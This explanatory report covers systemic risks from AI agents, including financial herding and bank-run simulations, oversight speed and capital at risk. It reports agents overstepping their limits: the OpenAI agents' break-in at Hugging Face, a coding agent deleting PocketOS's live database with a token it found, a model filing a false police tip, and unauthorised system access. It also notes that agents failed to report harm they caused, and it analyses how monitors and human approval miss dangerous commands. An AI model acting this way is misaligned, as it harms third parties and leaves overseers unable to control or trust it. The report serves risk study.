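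OpenAI locked away the model's weights, paused some training, and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August, if running in July, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

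### Power grids and welfare offices

Darius and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS describe how failures might spread through public services. In their power-grid scenario, separate agents forecast wind and solar output, balance local demand and keep the voltage stable. Because they must coordinate over slow or costly connections, the agents develop their own compact code. It works well in normal conditions, but engineers cannot read it, so they have trouble telling a fault from an ordinary message. A small malfunction or false signal then disrupts the agents' coordination, and lines or power stations start to fail one after another.

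The last step has happened without AI agents. In the Italian blackout of 2003, which Darius and colleagues cite, power failures disabled parts of the communication network that the grid depended on, which made the blackout worse. The earlier steps are more speculative. Agents trained together in laboratory experiments have invented such codes, but agents built on language models mostly exchange ordinary text. A grid operator could also refuse to install agents whose messages its engineers cannot read.

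The welfare scenario could happen with much less advanced technology. A benefits agency's agent scores an application and labels the applicant "high risk". The employment service's agent receives the label without the data behind it and records it as a fact, like the applicant's age. The tax office's agent does the same. If the agencies also use similar models and data, each may reach the same verdict, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Correcting the mistake at the benefits agency would not remove the copies of the label held by the other two.

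SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, is a partial precedent, though it was not an AI agent. Its risk reports could go to other agencies, and the people concerned did not learn of them. Darius and colleagues present the welfare case as a future scenario, and they know of no welfare office that yet uses groups of interacting agents. The welfare case still seems the more likely of the two, because the agents need only copy a label from one record to another.

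### Whether failures have spread between firms

There appears to be no well-documented case of one firm's agent failing and causing agents at other firms to fail, let alone across several sectors. The Hugging Face incident comes closest. Its harm crossed company boundaries, and Axios reports that the agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. But all the misbehaving agents belonged to OpenAI, and neither OpenAI nor METR reports that these agents caused any run by Hugging Face or anyone else to misbehave.

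Even within a single system, the danger may be manageable for now. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to limit, but Anderson suspects that the kinds of messages that would spread in practice are hard to reproduce in such experiments.

The lack of known cases between firms is only modestly reassuring. Few firms have agents that deal directly with other firms' agents, so there have been few chances for a failure to spread between firms. A case could also go unrecognised. The supermarket in the opening example would notice a stock shortage but might never learn that another company's agent had caused it.

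Nagaraj and Lee note that a hidden common fault and a spreading failure can both make losses at different firms rise together, so total losses would not reveal the cause. Investigators could often tell the two apart using detailed records of which agent read what, and when. A spreading failure takes time and follows the connections between agents, while a common fault also affects unconnected firms.

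## Agents that react alike in financial markets

Agents can cause harm together even when each one does what its owner wants, without making a mistake or passing a fault to another. Suppose share prices fall by 3% one morning and thousands of agents that manage savings respond by selling some of their clients' shares. Each sale sensibly limits one client's risk, but together the sales push prices down further.

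Agents sometimes react alike because they herd, meaning that they follow others instead of using their own information. They can also react alike without watching one another, because they apply the same rule to the same price or read the same news. Most of the research concerns finance, where prices make the combined effect easy to measure.

### How a fire sale builds

A fire sale is a hurried sale at prices below what a patient seller would get. Suppose bad news takes 2% off share prices. Many agents have a rule to hold fewer shares after a fall, so they sell, which takes off another 1%. That fall triggers the rule again and takes off another 0.5%, and so on, until prices are down 4%. The falls add up like the spreading failures described earlier, with κ, the size of each fall relative to the one before, in place of the branching ratio:

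total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

Here, though, the agents affect one another only through the price. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli derives κ for a simple market. κ is proportional to the agents' share of the market and to how much they sell after a given fall in price. In the example κ is 0.5, so doubling the agents' share would raise it to 1, and the formula would no longer give a limit on the fall.

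Real markets seem to have some protection, because the effect of a sale on the price tends to grow with the square root of the sale's size. Selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. When Kohli includes this in a full simulation, the threshold disappears for any agent share between 1% and 15%.

Simple trading programs have already caused this kind of trouble. On 6 May 2010, in the "Flash Crash", US share indexes fell by 5% to 6% in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report, US market regulators traced much of the fall to one investment company's program, which was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. It was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices began to recover after a five-second trading halt.

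The Flash Crash is a good precedent for the feedback, but it began with one large seller. The crash of October 1987 is a closer precedent for many agents reacting alike. Kohli recounts that by then investors had put $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell.

### How a deposit run builds

A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. A hypothetical bank owes depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash and loans that will pay $88 million if it holds them to maturity. If it has to sell loans early, buyers pay only 85 cents on the dollar.

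| Total withdrawn | Cash left | Loans left, at full value | Deposits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $88 million | $100 million |
| $20 million | $0 | $88 million | $80 million |
| $54 million | $0 | $48 million | $46 million |
| $71 million | $0 | $28 million | $29 million |

The bank pays the first $20 million of withdrawals from cash, without a loss. After that, each dollar withdrawn forces it to sell about $1.18 of loans. Once withdrawals pass about $65 million, it can no longer repay the remaining depositors in full. An agent that works this out has good reason to withdraw early if it expects others to do so, even though the bank could pay everyone if they all stayed.

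Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated such a bank with AI models as the depositors. Each simulation had fifteen depositors and lasted up to twelve rounds. The agents could not talk to one another, and they saw the bank's overall finances one round late. Each round, every agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to decide at random whether the agent withdrew.

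The bank failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%), although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. It failed in every run with four of the seven models and in none with a DeepSeek model. In a second experiment, creditors decided whether to renew a company's loans, and the company defaulted in 83% of runs, including all five with the DeepSeek model. A model that is safe in one setting may therefore not be safe in another.

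These rates are not forecasts for real banks, because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which the bank could survive but might well not. Their simulation also has no central bank or deposit insurer to calm depositors. But when they strengthened the bank's finances and retested four of the models, the bank still survived in only 3 of 20 simulations. All the depositors in each simulation used the same model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixture of models would do better.

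Bank runs can already happen very fast with human depositors. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. Agents might matter most for ordinary savers, who rarely check their bank's health but could have an agent that checks it every hour. Deposit insurance should remove much of these savers' reason to withdraw, provided their agents take it into account.

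### If agents defer to one another more under stress

Agents could also respond directly to one another. Nagaraj and Lee model this by making each agent's loss depend partly on the others' losses:

loss of agent k = λ × average loss of the other agents + ξ_k

Here λ measures deference, from 0 for an agent that ignores its peers to almost 1 for one that follows them closely. As before, ξ_k is the agent's own independent loss, with an average of μ. In a large group the average loss L therefore satisfies L = λL + μ, which gives:

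average loss per agent = μ / (1 − λ)

If λ never changes, deference makes losses larger but does not make some years worse than others. It also enlarges any common shock, doubling it when λ is 0.5.

Theorem 2.18 covers deference that rises under stress. Suppose μ is $2,000 a year, and λ is 0.2 in normal years but 0.8 in a crisis that comes once in 200 years. The average loss is then $2,500 in a normal year and $10,000 in a crisis. The expected loss is only about $2,540 a year, but expected shortfall at the 99% level is $6,250, because half of the worst 1% of years are crisis years. Adding more agents does not reduce this shortfall.

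The agents in this theorem share no model, tool or provider, so every firm could choose a different model and they could still all suffer losses at the same time. The result does depend on a crisis that reaches all the agents together. Nagaraj and Lee show that the extra risk shrinks towards zero as the agents are split into more groups whose crises occur independently. They concede that independence is a strong requirement, since a market-wide panic would reach every group.

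Nobody has tested whether agents defer more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee call this assumption a conjecture and suggest repeating an existing herding experiment with less time, conflicting evidence or a larger penalty for being wrong alone. If deference did not rise, Theorem 2.18 would have no practical importance.

### Whether agents herd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports the existing experiment. (Lee is an author of both works.) The experiment put AI models through a trading game that other researchers had run with financial professionals. Participants took turns trading one asset. Each had a private hint about its value and could see the earlier trades.

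According to Nagaraj and Lee's summary, the agents followed their own hint in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders ignore their own hints and follow earlier trades, appeared in 0% to 9% of the agents' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee suggest, based on this evidence, that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

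When Hansen and Lee told the agents to maximise profit, the agents began to join profitable cascades, though they passed up most of them. They also joined more unprofitable ones. A trading firm would very likely give its agents a similar instruction, so the results without it may understate the risk.

The agents also shared the human tendency to associate red with bad news and green with good. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, about a quarter of all decisions were plain errors, and cascades increased. Agents that share a tendency like this could make the same mistake together without copying one another.

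A larger experiment, reported in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. In it, 168,480 agents built on 13 models recommended songs. Each agent saw 48 unfamiliar titles, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could also see how many recommendations each song already had.

Those counts pulled the agents' choices away from what agents chose on their own. By the study's measure, the pull was on average four to nine times as strong as in a well-known experiment with people. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices moved back towards the songs that people liked independently. The agents showed no consistent correction of this kind. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the most popular songs were at the top of the list.

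The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. A trader with a useful private hint can weigh it against what the crowd does, but an agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles has very little evidence of its own. If so, agents may defer more to the crowd when their own evidence is poor, as it often is in a crisis. That would give Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture some indirect support, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle it. Hashemi and colleagues also warn that their comparison with humans is loose, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them.

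Herding can also depend on how agents learn what others think. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisits an earlier study that gave each agent a summary of its peers' answers. When the agents instead had to infer one another's opinions from a discussion, herding decreased and in some versions disappeared. Trading is probably closer to the original study, since a market price summarizes what others have done.

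None of this evidence comes from live trading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to agents in real markets. Results from small groups of agents may also not hold for larger ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) finds that the number of agents can change their collective behaviour in unexpected ways, and can even overturn the preferences they have individually.

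### A simulated market of savings agents

Agents can cause a fire sale without copying one another. Kohli's October 2026 simulation covers agents that invest clients' savings in the shares of 20 large US companies. Each agent checks its client's risk daily. Half the agents hold fewer shares when prices swing more widely, and 30% halve their holdings once the client is down more than 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after a large price move. The underlying returns are real data from 1990 to 2022.

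Kohli estimates how far the agents' own trading pushes down the share index over five days, and reports the fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Fragility therefore rises with adoption, but much less than proportionally.

The agents' design also affects the size of the falls. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents produced falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the adviser did. Each figure comes from only three random runs, and at 5% adoption the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79.

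Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the danger.

In September 2026 a single provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. Kohli calculates that, at that concentration, the views of any number of agents vary about as much as those of two independent investors. Surprisingly, the index falls did not grow with concentration. Among agents that acted strongly on their views, the five-day fall was 2.05% when the views were independent and 1.44% when they all used one provider.

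Most investment views are about how one share will perform relative to another. An agent that expects an airline to outperform a retailer buys the airline's shares and sells the retailer's, so money moves between companies but stays in the market. The whole index falls when agents sell shares for cash, which they do in the simulation mainly because of their risk rules. Agents built on different models can have the same risk rules.

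Kohli concludes that shared models instead cause crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares together. When agents acted more strongly on their views, extreme five-day moves in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, while index falls hardly changed. But this test did not vary the number of providers. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced crowding by only about 5% among agents with strong views, and had no clear effect otherwise. The simulation therefore gives better evidence linking crowding to shared views than to concentration among providers, perhaps because different providers' models already agree so much.

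Kohli also ran 240 varied simulated economies to see what predicts these index falls. A measure based on the size of the agents' combined trades, the market's volatility and its sensitivity to sales explained 56% of the variation in later falls, while provider concentration explained none.

To see what agents might have done in past crises, Kohli replayed seven of them with agents managing 10% of the market:

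| Episode | Largest fall without agents | Effect of agents on that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 points deeper |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | No clear effect |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper |
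| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | No clear effect |

Agents made the fast crash of 2020 much worse. In a slow decline such as that of 2008, they sold early and began to buy back before the market reached its lowest point, so prices fell sooner but not by more.

These figures depend on large simplifications. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Other investors appear only through the formula for price effects, so nobody in the simulation buys an asset because it has become cheap. The 10% share is also a scenario rather than an estimate. In a survey of 938 US investors in March 2026, 22% used AI to help with portfolio decisions, which is well short of letting an agent trade alone.

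### When the shared information is wrong

Provider concentration matters much more when one provider's model is wrong. In another test, Kohli gave agents a falsely gloomy view of the market for five days. When this affected only a provider with 80% of the agents, the index fell by as much as 1.05%. The fall was 0.67% for a provider with 40% of the agents and 0.19% for one of ten equal providers. When the false view reached every provider, the index fell by over 1.2% whether the market was concentrated or not. Having many providers therefore limits the damage from one bad model, but not from a false report that reaches all of them.

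*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tests how false information affects actual language models trading a single asset whose true value the researchers had set. When the information was sound, the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

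This was a harsh test, because the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, and real news is rarely unanimous. A separate experiment in the same paper is more worrying for the long run, because the more capable of the seven models tested behaved more alike. Coming from the same company made no clear difference to how alike two models were. If this holds for newer models, progress in AI could make markets more fragile when a false story spreads, while making them more accurate on ordinary days.

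Agents can also make the same mistakes when nobody has misled them. In the simulated market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders expected recent price trends to continue, as many people do, and acted on those expectations very consistently. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* links herding to trading agents that look up the same documents, which could easily happen even when firms use different models.

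### What central banks have said

Central bankers have warned about agents that trade alike, but they have not reported a case. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) covers a speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, at a European Central Bank forum in June. Breeden warned that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could "amplify volatility in stress" and might require new rules. Kohli notes that in 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the main financial authorities, raised herding and concentration as possible dangers of AI.

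The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in spring 2026 that AI was not yet used in ways that pose systemic risk. This is compatible with Breeden's warning, which was about what could happen if many firms came to use such agents. The committee neither repeated nor withdrew its spring judgement in its November record, but it sounded more worried about AI. It called cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability", partly because agents had become more capable. Its concerns about agents were mainly unintended actions, weak controls and shared suppliers, rather than simultaneous selling.

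The same record includes recent examples of simultaneous selling, none attributed to AI agents. Hedge funds that were cutting their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. Some also deepened the fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections. In South Korea, exchange-traded funds that invest with borrowed money showed how automatic rebalancing can worsen a fall in share prices. Agents with similar risk rules would add to this existing problem.

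### How far this applies outside finance

Similar reactions are most dangerous when each agent that leaves makes things worse for those that stay. Fu and colleagues found that the same models that caused most of the banks to fail did fairly well in a crowdfunding test, in which backers get their money back if a project misses its target. Agents could still hesitate, but waiting did no damage, and 77% of the projects went ahead.

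Agents in logistics could converge as quickly as those in finance. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of simulated freight markets, points out that AI shippers start with the same assumptions about carriers, so they favour the same ones from the outset without observing one another. But carriers can turn loads down, and the rejected loads give newcomers a chance to prove themselves. Limited capacity therefore spreads the work out, though it could still cause serious delays if a port closed and every agent tried to book the same few lorries.

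Shops' pricing agents could also raise or cut prices together within minutes. Most customers could wait or buy something else, so this would seldom stop a service that people rely on. Wholesale electricity markets look more exposed because electricity is costly to store and supply must match demand at every moment. It is unknown whether agents would behave there as they do in simulated share markets. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* leaves this question open for every field outside finance.

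## Speed of action and human oversight

An agent can take hundreds of actions in the time a person needs to read one alert. The damage it does before somebody stops it depends on three quantities:

loss before a stop = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes needed to notice and halt

Suppose a shop's agent makes two payments a minute and, after a faulty update, overpays by $5 each time. If the shopkeeper takes an hour to notice and halt it, the shop loses $600. An agent that makes 200 payments a minute loses the same $600 in 36 seconds. An agent that is a hundred times faster therefore gives its owner a hundredth of the time to react before the same loss occurs. The loss keeps growing until someone halts the agent or the account runs out of money.

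### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, with no AI agents involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

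Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute and lost an average of $115 on each, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. This estimate is rough because the loss came from about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, and smaller positions would probably have been cheaper to unwind.

Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes was spent trying to halt the program. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then developed the same fault. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts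 and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have triggered within about a second.

Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. But the market kept working, so this was a very large loss at one firm rather than a systemic failure. According to an SEC press release (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

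The Hugging Face incident shows a similar gap between noticing and halting, since OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an early alert.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working in a separate test environment. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

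In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Customers had 48 hours to undo a database deletion made through Railway's website, but a delete command sent directly by a program took effect immediately.

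OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions "significant data loss", but Railway and the founder of PocketOS say Railway later restored the data. Railway had kept its own disaster backups, and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

Nobody watching the agent could realistically have understood the command and stopped it in nine seconds. A person could have prevented the deletion only by rejecting the command before it ran. The speed relation fits this case poorly because a single command did all the damage, and an agent that took one action an hour would have caused the same outage with it. The size of the loss depended on the agent's reach and on the repair time, which was 12,000 times as long as the deletion.

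### A false tip that took 81 days to report

Slow discovery of an agent's actions can matter as much as the speed of those actions. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

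The harm was small because the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody had forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among unintended actions with "minimal real-world impact". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

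A delay of 81 days would cost far more if the mistake were repeated. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly refuses 20 claims a day, worth $500 each. After 81 days, the insurer would owe customers $810,000, even though the agent never did anything fast or dramatic. The agent's reports might not reveal the mistake, since agents in the rebuilt incidents described earlier often failed to mention the harm they caused.

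Even a company that looks for past errors can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test in January 2026. Anthropic found the incident only in August, because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the relevant ones. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found no other cases as serious. Few firms that use agents could afford a search on this scale, and many may not keep the records it would need.

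### Four forms of oversight

People can oversee an agent before, during or after its work:

| Form of oversight | When a person steps in | Can it prevent an irreversible action? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each action | Yes, if the person spots the danger |
| Approval of risky actions only | Before the actions that a rule or program flags | Yes, if the action is flagged and the person spots the danger |
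| Monitoring with a power to stop | While the agent works | Only if the person stops the agent first |
| Review afterwards | Hours to months later | No, but it can prevent a repeat |

Approving every action gives a person the most control, but it slows the agent to that person's speed. Checking only risky actions is much faster, but someone must first decide which ones are risky. Monitoring works best against damage that builds up over many actions, as the damage at Knight did. Review afterwards suits mistakes that a firm can still correct, such as the refused insurance claims.

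The first form used to be the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would use an automated check instead. Large companies and some other customers still had to opt in.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on an agent's actions. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its own project. For most other actions, a quick filter decides whether the action might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reasons about anything the filter flags. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so it judges what the agent does. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision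 to a person.

In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

### How many reviewers a firm would need

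Suppose a firm runs 10,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day. A program flags 1% of the actions, and a person spends two minutes on each flag:

10,000 × 200 × 1% × 2 minutes = 40,000 minutes, or about 670 hours a day

The firm needs about 95 reviewers, each working seven hours a day. If people had to approve every action, it would need about 9,500, or nearly one per agent.

Most of the flags would be false alarms. Suppose 200 actions a day are dangerous, or one in 10,000, and the firm's program is as accurate as Anthropic's check. It would flag about 166 of the dangerous actions, along with about 8,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would see about 48 false alarms for every real danger. Approving a flagged action would nearly always be right, which would make it hard to keep reading carefully.

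A firm with enough reviewers to handle separate failures could still have too few when a common shock makes many agents fail together. If a bad model update made the program flag ten times as many actions, the same 95 people would need ten days to review one day's flags. The firm would then have to interrupt its service while agents wait for review, or let reviewers skim. Other firms using the same model would face the same choice that day and have no reviewers to lend.

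### How often people approve without checking

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests, while the company's article on how the automated check works gives 93%. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so these high approval rates don't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused an AI agent's requests. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

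The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total blocked to 943. Both the testers and the check allowed the remaining 110.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own systems. Developers might therefore be more careful, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful too. A reviewer whose only job is to spend two minutes on each flag would probably do better than either group. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, since the testers also had little at stake at the start.

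Data from real use support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

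Many users let the agent act without their approval. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command.

The longest unsupervised runs have also grown. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. An unofficial summary of the study, jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, dates the rise to between October 2025 and January 2026. Such runs are exceptional, and the summary gives a median of 45 seconds. But a user who leaves an agent alone for 45 minutes gives it as much time as Knight's program had.

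### Autonomy and harm in the incident registry

In the Agent Incident Registry's main group of records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. This seems to conflict with the claim that human supervision adds little protection.

The rise mostly reflects how each kind of incident becomes public. Some records describe real attacks and accidents, which usually involve realised harm. Others describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, which almost never do. The mix differs greatly between levels of autonomy, as the counts from Kumar and colleagues show:

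| Level of autonomy | Records | Share with realised harm | Share describing real attacks or accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Needs approval for important actions | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% |

The last two columns are almost the same except for semi-autonomous systems. Researchers have published many weaknesses in assistants, which lowers the share of assistant records with realised harm without making assistants any safer.

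Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for their full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of records. The results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. These figures are unreliable too, because the approval group has only one or two records of some types.

The registry also cannot show how much harm approval prevents, because there is usually nothing to report when a person refuses a dangerous command. No one knows how many agents work at each level of autonomy, so a rate of harm per agent cannot be calculated. Greater autonomy may well cause more harm, since it lets an agent take more actions before anyone checks them, but these percentages are not evidence that it does.

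### When monitoring comes too late

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that detection and repair "cannot work" against irreversible harm. If nobody can undo the damage, none of the loss can be recovered, however good the monitoring is.

This is true of monitoring that starts after the action. It is true of all review only if, as assumed earlier, review never stops an irreversible action beforehand. A later chapter of the monograph similarly assumes that controls operating while agents run cannot change how often irreversible failures occur. The chance of such a failure is then the same under every monitoring policy.

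The conclusion that monitoring makes no difference comes largely from the assumption that it cannot intercept any failures, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose irreversible failures would occur at an average rate of two a century. If monitoring intercepted none of them, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 18%. If people intercepted 13.6%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the chance would fall only to 16%. If an automated check intercepted 89%, it would fall to about 2%.

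Existing systems intercept some actions before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that checks the company's internal tests for attempts to leave the test environment. The monitor blocks any attempt it detects, ends the task and alerts a person. Claude Code's automated check also stopped an agent that was about to destroy training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The assumption that agents' actions can't be stopped in time is too strong for agents whose actions must pass such checks, but it fits an agent that can send a delete command straight to a hosting company, as the one at PocketOS did.

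If many firms use the same automated check, they will all miss the same dangerous actions, so the check becomes another source of shocks that hit many firms at once. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model, the part of the danger that monitoring misses does not average out as agents are added. In the version Anthropic described, Claude Code's check ran on a Claude model, so one company supplied both the agent and the check.

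Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that arises only when many actions are combined. In a deposit run, each withdrawal is what the client wants and would pass any sensible check. Only someone who could see the withdrawals of many agents together would recognise the danger.

### Making actions reversible

Firms can avoid some of these problems by making fewer actions irreversible. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to cover deletion commands sent by programs, and also began delaying the deletion of backups. An agent can still send the same command, but the customer can now undo it immediately. This makes monitoring useful again, because a person who notices the mistake can still recover the data.

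The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. Forty-eight hours is more than enough for a missing database, which customers report almost immediately, but it would not have helped with a false tip that took 81 days to discover. Firms therefore need longer delays, or better detection, for mistakes whose effects nobody notices at first.

Some actions cannot wait for human review. A broker that held every trade for two days would lose its customers, and a hospital may need a medicine within the hour. Other actions can wait but cannot be undone, such as sending patients' records to the wrong person. Only checks made before these actions are useful. A bank could let its agents make routine payments at once and hold only unusually large ones, which would leave most customers unaffected.

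Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if such requests are rare enough for people to read them properly. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual requests. They seem to read the plans, though they may reject one because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

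## Capital at risk and who bears it

The money at stake when agents fail can be measured in three ways. Exposed value is the value of everything agents could damage or lose with the access they have. Expected yearly loss is the average over many years, most of them uneventful. Capital at risk is the loss to plan for in a bad year, measured here by expected shortfall, which is the average loss across the worst 1% of years. The same group of firms can have $10 billion exposed, expect to lose $130 million a year, and need to plan for a loss of more than $3 billion in a bad year.

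### A thousand firms and one shared fault

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an agent failure that costs $10 million, the most each firm's agents could lose. The total exposed value is $10 billion. On average, ten firms have such a failure each year, so the expected annual loss is $100 million.

If the firms fail independently, the number of failures per year has a standard deviation of about 3. In the worst 1% of years, at least 18 firms fail, and an average of about 19 fail in those years. Capital at risk is therefore about $190 million, less than twice the expected loss.

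Now suppose that 600 of the firms use the same model, and that once in 200 years, on average, a fault in it makes all 600 fail, at a cost of $6 billion. The fault has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, so it adds only 0.005 × $6 billion, or $30 million, to the expected annual loss.

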